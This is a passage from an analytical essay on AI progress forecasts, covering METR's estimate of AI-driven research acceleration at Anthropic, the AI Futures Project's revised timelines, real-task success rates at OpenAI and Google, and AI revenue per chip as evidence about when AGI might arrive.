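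| Productivity of researchers | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kwa's lower limit) | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 6x (staff polls with Mythos 5) | 2.1x to 2.4x | 1.4x to 1.6x |
| 12x (staff polls in October) | 2.6x to 3.5x | 1.6x to 2.0x |

So the October polls are compatible with METR's estimate, even at the elasticity that makes compute a severe bottleneck. This doesn't confirm either number, because staff could be exaggerating their gains while some other cause accounts for the difference.

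The table also shows why METR's finding doesn't settle the second pivot. All elasticities in this range imply a similar speed-up so far, but very different speed-ups later. A company's progress could double under an elasticity of either 0.7 or 1, but 0.7 would keep overall progress below about 2.9 times its old pace, while 1 would set no limit.

### The September system card

In September, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with the model) that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, reported 1.7x.

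These figures are more consistent with METR's than they appear. METR's 1.9x is higher than the 1.7x because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains. Three of these models finished training between July and October. METR's figure also covers acceleration from every cause, not just AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, so METR's central estimate also puts AI's contribution below a doubling. The rate has also only just approached 2x, so it can't yet have been sustained at that level.

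The parties disagree about what this means for Anthropic's safety rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had passed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also says that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

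### What the redactions leave out

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. The remaining evidence is mainly the AECI trend, the interviews and the polls. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than it should have to.

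Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that its own staff are unsure how to combine it. The redacted material therefore may not simply add to the evidence for 2x.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions, but said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

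Critics cited by Mother Jones also question METR's independence, because its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the co-author's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. None of this suggests that the 2x figure is invented. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and METR said that Anthropic's own risk report understated the problem, which a group following its sponsor's wishes would be unlikely to do.

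### How one report moved a forecast

Five days later the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its forecast of when AI researchers will become superhuman, meaning that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now give medians from May to November 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's own median had been around 2030, as Mowshowitz records, so a single report accounts for most of a three-year shift.

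The shift was large because the finding fitted the group's model badly. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of projecting the new trend.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
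|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains reported by staff keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Each index point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
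| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. On this view, it is the main thing companies still need human researchers for.

The six similar answers are weaker support than they look, because several methods start from data about Anthropic, and the first and last depend directly on METR's estimate. If the true speed-up were 1.3x, all six would have to be revised together or lose their justification. The full model also gives a later answer when Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress by 1.2x in May, since a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the model's typical path. They have not worked out why the model missed the acceleration, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

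They also say that a 1.7x speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The lead looks shorter if algorithms supply half of progress, as the scenario assumes. An overall pace of 1.7x then requires algorithmic progress of 2.4x, and the fictional OpenBrain reaches 3x in January 2027. Either way, the speed-up is now roughly on the scenario's schedule, even though its authors had spent a year moving their dates later.

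Some people who take the report seriously drew more cautious conclusions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and thinks some people are overreacting. He also argues that the companies had been reporting an acceleration for months, so anyone who changed their mind in November had ignored earlier evidence. This criticism relies partly on hindsight. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might have reflected an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's data, which Todd didn't have, now weakens the compute explanation.

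### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In November, Ramez Naam made the most substantial case against these forecasts in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He objects to using benchmark scores to predict how long a task AI can handle. METR's time horizon at 80% success had reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to extend the trend and estimated a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models.

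Data from inside two companies suggest that AI can handle only much shorter tasks than benchmark projections imply. OpenAI published month-by-month success rates on its own research work in September and updated them in November. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. From these, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that the benchmark projections are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed required human intervention.

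Part of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A research task that takes an OpenAI expert 16 minutes could therefore count as well over two hours on METR's scale. The remaining gap is a factor of three to four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

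A constant gap would also mean a shorter delay than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if time horizons double every four months, real work lags the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's measured task length grew much more slowly than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* predicted. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and benchmarks will be a poor guide to when AI can replace researchers.

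But four months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed. People hand over harder work as their tools improve, which can hold the success rate down even as the tools get better. OpenAI could rule this out by giving old and new models the same tasks.

A short autonomous time horizon is also consistent with METR's finding. The employees METR interviewed said the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance. A researcher who hands over dozens of 15-minute tasks a day and corrects the failures could gain a great deal from a system that can't work unsupervised for an afternoon. Naam's data are more relevant to the AI Futures Project's next step, in which AI goes from speeding up human researchers to replacing them.

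OpenAI's estimate of its own progress challenges METR more directly. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found on a measure similar to AECI that its models' pace of improvement had increased only slightly, although many employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If heavy AI use doubles the pace of progress at one company, it should have a similar effect at its closest competitor.

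One explanation is that Anthropic was partly catching up, which is easier than leading. Naam thinks this accounts for much of the acceleration visible in its public models. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The public evidence suggests that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but how much is uncertain. It is too early to assume that the whole industry now moves twice as fast.

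### The reference calculation with faster algorithms

The simplest way to include the speed-up is to double algorithmic progress, from 0.48 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year. With compute still growing fivefold a year, effective compute then grows by 1.65 orders of magnitude a year, and the gap of 4 orders of magnitude closes in 2.4 years instead of 3.4.

This is a cautious translation of METR's result, because METR estimates that overall progress has doubled, including the part from more compute. On the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, which the Epoch index resembles, scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If scores rise twice as fast, effective compute is growing by 2.35 orders of magnitude a year. If compute growth has not changed, algorithms must be supplying 1.65 of these, about 3.5 times their former contribution. Doubling only algorithmic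 progress would make overall progress 1.4 times as fast, which happens to match METR's estimate when it includes other developers' models.

| Speed-up | Years if compute grows 5x a year | Years if compute grows 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Overall progress 1.3x (METR's low case) | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Algorithmic progress 2x | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Overall progress 1.7x (the part due to AI) | 2.0 | 2.8 |
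| Overall progress 2x (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Overall progress 3x (METR's high case) | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that hardware spending stays flat while algorithmic progress continues at the faster rate in each row. This is optimistic, since Anthropic achieved its speed-up while its compute was growing, and part of that speed-up might disappear if the growth stopped.

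If compute stays on trend, the speed-ups in METR's estimated range bring the end of the crossing forward by between ten months and a little over two years. The AI Futures Project moved further than this mainly because it expects the speed-up to keep growing. The speed-up has more effect on forecasts that assume a hardware slowdown, because algorithms would then supply most of the remaining progress. However, a faster-rising score does little to address doubts about whether such scores measure the distance to AGI.

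### Data that would settle the size of the speed-up

Anthropic's record of its algorithmic efficiency, which METR has seen but the public can't, would help most. A yearly figure for how much compute the company needs to reach a fixed level of performance, in pretraining and in later training, would show whether the pace of progress has doubled. It would also not depend on an index whose tests the best models already nearly max out. The company could publish the figure without helping competitors much, either as a ratio to 2024 that leaves out the methods or after a six-month delay.

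To separate AI's contribution from other causes, we need to know how fast the other inputs to research grew, especially compute for experiments, spending on data and the number of researchers. If these inputs grew no faster after October 2025 than before, METR's 80% figure would look reasonable. If compute for experiments had tripled since then, Imas and Garicano's explanation would be better.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also resolve much of their apparent disagreement by running each other's measurements. Anthropic would publish success rates by task length in OpenAI's format, using a fixed set of real research tasks that it reruns with every new model. OpenAI would let METR calculate its acceleration the way METR did for Anthropic, including unreleased models. If OpenAI still showed only a small increase, a good part of Anthropic's 1.9x would probably be due to Anthropic catching up.

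Some of this may come soon, since McCandlish says that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress within weeks. Even without new disclosures, the pace over the next six months will be informative, because the forecasts for 2027 assume more than a steady 2x speedup. If each advance in AI is speeding up the next, scores should rise faster between October 2026 and April 2027 than in the preceding year. If they rise at the same doubled rate, AI will have given research a large one-time boost, and the 2027 dates will depend on how much research taste the models still lack.

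## Revenue and the value earned per chip

Erdil argues that no benchmark measures the ability to do remote work, so forecasters who extrapolate scores have to guess how high they must go before AI can do people's jobs. Revenue at least has a threshold, the roughly $20 trillion a year that he estimates remote work pays worldwide. It is also harder to inflate by accident. A developer can train a model towards a test without noticing, but customers eventually stop paying for an agent that does nothing useful for them.

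Revenue is also an imperfect measure. It falls when a company cuts prices while its models do the same work as before, and it can lag well behind capability.

AI revenue equals the number of chips multiplied by the revenue per chip. The first pivot was partly about the number of chips, and the third is about revenue per chip. If revenue per chip stays flat, AI companies' revenue can grow only as fast as they install chips. People with short timelines expect revenue per chip to jump once AI agents are as reliable as an ordinary worker. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, so each extra AI worker costs little more than electricity and wear on the server.

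This argument has a gap, because cheap copies reduce the cost of the work but don't necessarily raise revenue. If several companies offer equally good agents, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit goes to customers. Revenue per chip jumps only if a company has an agent that its rivals can't match, or if chips become so scarce that their price rises.

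### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Until October 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaks to learn the leading AI labs' revenue. On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that an amended filing a week later showed revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter.

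The listing went ahead in November. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, put the first day's closing price at just over $97. (The company's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 looks alarming but is mostly an accounting charge, which arose because investors' convertible notes became more valuable.)

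Subtracting the published totals from one another gives a quarterly series.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 131% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

This looks like the kind of jump that the pivot is about. Revenue grew about 48% a quarter, then more than 130% in each of two quarters, and then at almost exactly the old rate again. By June, quarterly revenue was about 2.6 times what the old rate would have produced. Anthropic's coding tools are the obvious candidate cause, since reports of its success in 2026 credit them more than anything else.

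Growth may have slowed in the third quarter because Anthropic ran short of chips rather than customers. The company's filing, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), describes "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic has an incentive to tell investors this, but it also bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which a company with idle chips wouldn't do.

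OpenAI's figures are unaudited and come from people who saw its presentations to investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. OpenAI's run rate, its latest revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports the same run rate at the end of November and quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's projections. If December is no better, OpenAI's revenue will have grown by about 25% in the fourth quarter, half the rate of the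 third.

The two companies' revenue totals are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Assuming those partners kept a fifth of each sale, Anthropic's revenue after their share would be about a tenth lower than the reported figure.

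### Where the figure of $10,000 comes from

The post behind the five pivots says that current AI earns about $10,000 a year per H100 and credits the figure to Erdil. He divided the AI industry's global revenue, which he put in the low tens of billions of dollars, by the world's supply of data-centre compute, which he put in the low millions of H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one H100 provides, which allows different chips to be added together.)

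Neither number is exact. Erdil estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2024. An H100 performs about 10^15, so this was equivalent to 4 million H100s. Each would have earned $10,000 if the industry's revenue had been $40 billion, but $5,000 if it had been $20 billion. The $10,000 figure was therefore a round number that could easily have been wrong by a factor of two.

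The figure is an average over chips that do different things. Some serve paying customers, but others train new models, run researchers' experiments or serve free chatbot users. Many belong to companies such as Meta, which use them to choose advertisements and posts and do not record the resulting income as AI revenue. An agent could become much more valuable per chip without moving this average much, because it would run on only some of the chips.

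Erdil thought the number was meaningful because it is close to world output per person, and because he estimates that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. By these estimates, AI was earning about as much as people do from the same amount of computation. The comparison is loose, since chips run overnight and output per person includes children and pensioners, but it is evidence against the idea that AI is already orders of magnitude more productive than a human.

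More importantly, he observed that the value earned per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT's release, although models had improved enormously. All the growth in revenue came from adding chips. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI automates the whole economy and said that a decrease by 2030 wouldn't surprise him.

### Scoring the third bet

The short-timeline side wins the third bet if revenue per deployed H100 exceeds $100,000 by the end of 2027, and the sceptics win if it stays close to $10,000. The post does not define a winner between those levels. This gap matters because the best-documented company now falls in that range.

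Anthropic doesn't publish how many chips it uses, but it does publish what it spends on them. If it pays about the market rent for its computing power, then

revenue per chip-year = (revenue / compute cost) × hourly rent × 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The first factor is how much revenue a dollar of compute brings in, and the rest is what a chip costs for a year. The Tribune puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses at $9.9 billion in the third quarter, 382% more than a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that they rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months. This implies a nine-month total of $18.8 billion, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half of the year.

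In that half, each dollar of compute brought in $1.83. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a chip costs $17,520 a year and earns about $32,000. For a chip to earn $100,000 a year at the same rent, each dollar of compute would have to bring in $5.70.

H100s now rent for more than $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, so $2 was about right at the start of the year.

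| Company and period | Revenue per dollar of compute | Per H100 at $2 an hour | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $0.67 | $12,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $1.83 | $32,000 | $44,000 | $57,000 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.71 | $30,000 | $41,000 | $53,000 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $0.80 | $14,000 | $19,000 | $25,000 |
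| Needed for $100,000 | | $5.71 | $4.17 | $3.23 |

OpenAI's row assumes that a quarter of its expected $50 billion compute bill for 2026 fell in the third quarter.

In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's chips each earned close to Erdil's figure of $10,000. A year later they each earned about $41,000 at the transaction price, roughly three and a half times as much. Revenue per dollar of compute rose by a factor of about 2.5, and higher chip prices account for the rest. Erdil didn't expect such an increase so soon. But the increase stopped in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.71 from $1.83 in the first half of the year. The decline from the second quarter alone was probably steeper, since Anthropic's adjusted operating margin rose from minus 13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second.

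The estimate's most serious weakness is that Anthropic's compute bill covers training and experiments as well as serving customers, so the ratio can improve merely because a growing company spreads its training costs over more sales. Suppose that serving customers always costs 40 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic would then have spent about $0.6 billion on serving and $1.5 billion on everything else in the third quarter of 2025, and $6.8 billion on serving and $3.1 billion on everything else a year later. The ratio would have risen from 0.67 to 1.71 even though the chips that serve customers had become no more productive. At that serving cost, the ratio could never exceed 2.5, and the bet would be out of reach at current rents.

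Anthropic also doesn't pay the market rent. Its long-term contracts cost much less per chip than its short-term ones, and some of its suppliers, such as Amazon and Google, design their own chips. If its average price is below $2.74, it gets more computing power for its money than the table assumes and earns less from each unit.

The bet is also ambiguous about whether to count newer chips individually or as H100-equivalents. A B200, Nvidia's next generation after the H100 and H200, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, or $83,000 a year, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At Anthropic's ratio, such a chip would earn about $143,000 a year, so anyone counting physical chips could already declare the bet won, mainly because Nvidia now puts more computing power into each one.

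For the short-timeline side to win the bet on the stricter count at October's rent, Anthropic would have to bring in $4.17 for every dollar it spends on compute. Compute, including training, would then take up only 24% of its revenue, compared with 58% now. That seems unlikely by the end of 2027 while competitors are cutting prices. It would be easier to win through higher rents. If Anthropic kept bringing in $1.71 per dollar of compute, as it does now, revenue per H100 would pass $100,000 if rents rose to $6.70 an hour. The short-timeline side could therefore win because of a severe chip shortage, even though a shortage is one of the main reasons to expect AGI later.

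### An estimate for all the world's chips

Erdil's figure covered the whole industry, so the fairest comparison is with the whole industry today, which we can roughly estimate from the Epoch AI figures given earlier. OpenAI had slightly more than 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Judging by the two companies' compute bills that year, Anthropic had perhaps 40% as many, for a combined total of a little over 2 million. The two used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute, so the world had between 11 and 15 million. If the stock has since grown 2.5-fold a year, it reached 19 to 27 million by August 2026.

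In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI together had $27 billion in revenue, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Divided among the world's chips, that is about $4,000 to $6,000 per chip per year. Even if all other sellers of AI services, which this figure excludes, together had as much revenue, the result would be between $8,000 and $11,000, in line with Erdil's estimate in 2025.

The chip count could be off by a third or more, but no plausible correction would bring the average close to $100,000, which would require about $2 trillion of annual AI revenue today. If the bet is read literally and every deployed chip is counted, the sceptics are well ahead. Anthropic, which sells the most AI agents, nevertheless earns several times the average. It would be more useful to bet on whether other companies can do the same, because Anthropic's gain could have come partly from taking customers that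 OpenAI would otherwise have served.

### Cheaper tokens and longer answers

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. People with short timelines expect specialised chips and more efficient models to cut the cost of each useful token by a factor of 100. People with long timelines answer that reasoning models and agents need 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens for each answer. Both can be right, because

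cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

If the price per token falls a hundredfold, a task that needs ten times as many tokens as before costs a tenth as much, while one that needs a thousand times as many costs ten times as much. Old tasks therefore get cheaper while the newest and hardest ones can get more expensive, and both trends can continue indefinitely as models take on longer work.

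Erdil has a theory of why the cost of using AI for new tasks should keep rising relative to the cost of a human. Evolution did not shape the brain for arithmetic, and computers are billions of times faster at it. They are only about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at agentic work such as compiling a research report. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines. If the pattern holds, AI will have its smallest advantage on the last tasks it learns, which is why Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces.

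The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on three points, and a difference in speed may not match the difference in cost. A model ten times faster than a researcher could cost a hundred times less per report. Erdil's comparison also describes agents as they were in early 2025.

Recent prices support the idea that tokens are getting cheaper, at least for a given quality. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range. Anthropic estimates that price reductions and discounts lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second, which is only 3% to 4% of its sales. Over the same months, chips became more expensive to rent, including the six-year-old A100, and rents for the H200 rose by 160% between January and the autumn. If companies charge less per token while paying more per chip, they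 must be getting more tokens out of each chip, accepting lower margins, or both. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, so lower margins account for at least some of the difference.

Rising rents for old chips fit Erdil's claim that supply limits inference more than demand does, but they fit less well with his broader pessimism. Customers who bid up the price of a chip designed in 2020 presumably have a worthwhile use for it. An H100 now rents for about $24,000 a year, more than twice what Erdil thought the average one earned.

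Rents also give some indication of what chip owners expect. If they were confident that an H100 would soon earn its operator $100,000 a year, they would not lease it for $24,000 a year on multi-year terms. Markets have misjudged AI before, and an owner with loans to repay may prefer a guaranteed income. Still, people with a lot of money at stake seem to expect strong demand rather than a tenfold jump.

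### From revenue growth to a date

The AI Futures Project began using revenue in its forecasts in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The forecast depends on how much effective compute such an AI requires, which nobody can observe in advance. They therefore choose an observable quantity that grows with effective compute, decide what value it would have when the automated coder arrives, and work out how much effective compute would produce that value. At first they used only METR's time horizons for this, and they added coding uplift at the same time as revenue.

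They published a simplified calculation that uses the trend in uplift to estimate a date for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over normal speed. He thought this gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

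A revenue forecast needs the same three inputs: the present level, the growth rate and a threshold. The threshold is the hardest to set, because an AI company with a perfect automated coder might earn $300 billion a year or $3 trillion, depending on how much it charged, how many rivals had one and how quickly customers adopted it. Lifland and colleagues trust uplift most, partly because its threshold is much less uncertain than that of time horizons.

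The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find "somewhat encouraging". This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the thresholds and because uplift and revenue depend on the same coding tools. After combining the methods with other considerations, and assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, the three forecasters gave median dates for the automated coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). They disagree far more about the risk of a long delay than about the median. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

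Erdil's $20 trillion can serve as the revenue threshold for AGI itself. To reach it, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would have to grow 185-fold from its third-quarter level. That assumes AI's work will sell for what people charge now. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of the human wage, AI could do all remote work for $2 trillion, only about 19 times what the two companies earn now.

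| Growth in combined revenue | What it stands for | $2 trillion | $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6x a year | The past year continues | 2028 | 2029 |
| 2.5x a year | Revenue per chip is flat and chips grow at today's rate | 2029 | 2032 |
| 1.5x a year | Revenue per chip is flat and factories limit chip production | 2033 | 2039 |
| 5.6x at first, with the growth rate falling 30% at each doubling | The slowdown Erdil expected for Nvidia's revenue | 2029 | About 2040 |

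The dates range from 2028 to about 2040, although every row starts with the same accounts. They still favour short timelines more than Erdil's essay did. Applying his preferred slowdown to the labs' revenue instead of Nvidia's gives $20 trillion about five years before his median date. This is partly because the labs are growing much faster than Nvidia was, from a lower base.

### When revenue misleads

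Revenue could grow enormously without AI getting close to general competence. Programming is well paid, done entirely on computers and easy to check, so AI companies could build a very large business on it while their models remained poor at most other jobs. Outsiders can't easily tell how many kinds of work Anthropic's revenue comes from. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier, so demand is widespread. But the five largest customers supplied a quarter of its revenue, and many companies could all be buying the same programming tool.

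If AI revenue comes mostly from programming, extrapolating it would overestimate later growth. Revenue would appear to grow exponentially until most programmers used agents heavily, and then growth would suddenly slow to the rate at which AI learned other work. A breakdown of revenue by occupation would show this long before the total did, but none of the companies publishes one.

Another risk is a bubble, in which customers pay more than the product is worth or suppliers sell it below cost. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was minus 109% in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, and investors covered the difference. It might lose some of that revenue if it had to charge enough to break even, although much of its spending goes on future models rather than serving current customers. Anthropic is in a sounder position, having made a profit of about 15% before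 share-based pay and donations. But it has promised to spend $895 billion, almost all of it on compute, and half of this is due before December 2030, or about $107 billion a year. At today's ratio of revenue to compute spending, it would need revenue averaging about $180 billion a year over those four years to cover this, nearly three times its current rate.

Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. A company that enforces those policies would not want to include that revenue in its forecasts.

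*The tables have turned on AI sceptics (2026)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies' revenue growth should worry doubters. Companies with several billion dollars of revenue almost never grow by more than 100% a year, yet OpenAI grew by 200% to 300% in 2025, and Anthropic tripled its annualised revenue in a single quarter of 2026. The post concedes that it would be foolish to project this forward, since tripling every quarter would mean growing about 80-fold in a year. Growth did slow within months. Moderna had a similar burst in 2021, when its quarterly revenue more than doubled as it began selling a Covid vaccine on a large scale, but its revenue later collapsed as the emergency passed. There is no comparable reason for demand for AI to vanish, but Moderna's case shows that record growth can come from a single product meeting an urgent need.

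These objections make revenue a much weaker guide to when AGI will arrive than to what AI can already do. If agents could already do most remote work, their sellers would have to be charging almost nothing for it, or customers would have to be ignoring it, because revenue is only half a percent of what that work pays. So revenue is fairly good evidence that AGI, in the sense of full automation, had not arrived by late 2026.

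### How much the pivot moves the median

For someone who judges AGI by revenue, as Erdil does, the forecast depends mostly on this quantity. If revenue per chip stays flat, the date depends on hardware alone and falls between 2032 and 2039 in the table, provided AI work is priced the same as human work. Another tenfold rise in revenue per chip, across all chips, would bring the 2032 date forward by 2.5 years and the 2039 date by almost six.

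If AGI is defined by capability, revenue matters only because it pays for compute, and weak revenue would delay AGI much more than strong revenue would bring it forward. If disappointing revenue stopped spending from growing, the gap in the reference calculation would take 6.4 years to close instead of 3.4, or as many as 16 if algorithmic progress slowed along with compute. A jump in revenue would help keep spending on trend towards the end of the decade, but factories and power plants already limit how fast spending can grow.

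The current evidence falls between these cases. Anthropic earns enough from its models to pay for the compute it currently uses, which was not true a year earlier. OpenAI doesn't, and the fleet as a whole earns about as much per chip as before. This evidence makes a collapse in spending less likely than it looked in 2025, but it gives little support to median forecasts that depend on revenue per chip rising tenfold by the end of next year.

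### Figures that would settle it

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its quarterly reports will be the most useful evidence. The most important figure is revenue per dollar of compute. If it rises from $1.71 to above $3 during 2027 while compute rents stay near their present level, the jump in early 2026 was the start of a larger increase. If it stays below $2, Anthropic's revenue can grow only about as fast as its spending on compute.

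A breakdown of that spending between serving customers and developing models would be even more useful. It would show whether each chip serving customers earns more than before, or whether the company has just grown and is spreading its research costs over more revenue. Anthropic could publish the breakdown once a year without revealing anything about its methods.

Outsiders can now follow rents more easily because S&P Global Energy has started daily price assessments for renting H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips in the United States, in dollars per hour and in dollars per million output tokens. These assessments would provide an agreed rent for the formula. To score the bet worldwide, somebody would have to combine that rent with a current count of working chips and the AI revenue of Google, Microsoft and the Chinese companies, without counting a cloud company's rent and a lab's sales as separate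 income.

To resolve the dispute over inference cost, researchers also need data on the price of finished work. A research group could choose a fixed set of a few hundred real assignments that take from ten minutes to a week, and record every six months the lowest cost of having an AI complete each one adequately, including failed attempts and human checking. If the cost of week-long assignments falls as fast as that of ten-minute ones, Erdil's expectation that the last tasks will be the expensive ones is wrong. If week-long assignments still cost about as much as a human's wage while short ones become almost free, AI could be capable of nearly all remote work for years before it is cheap enough to take over that work.

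## Partial automation: is half the work enough?

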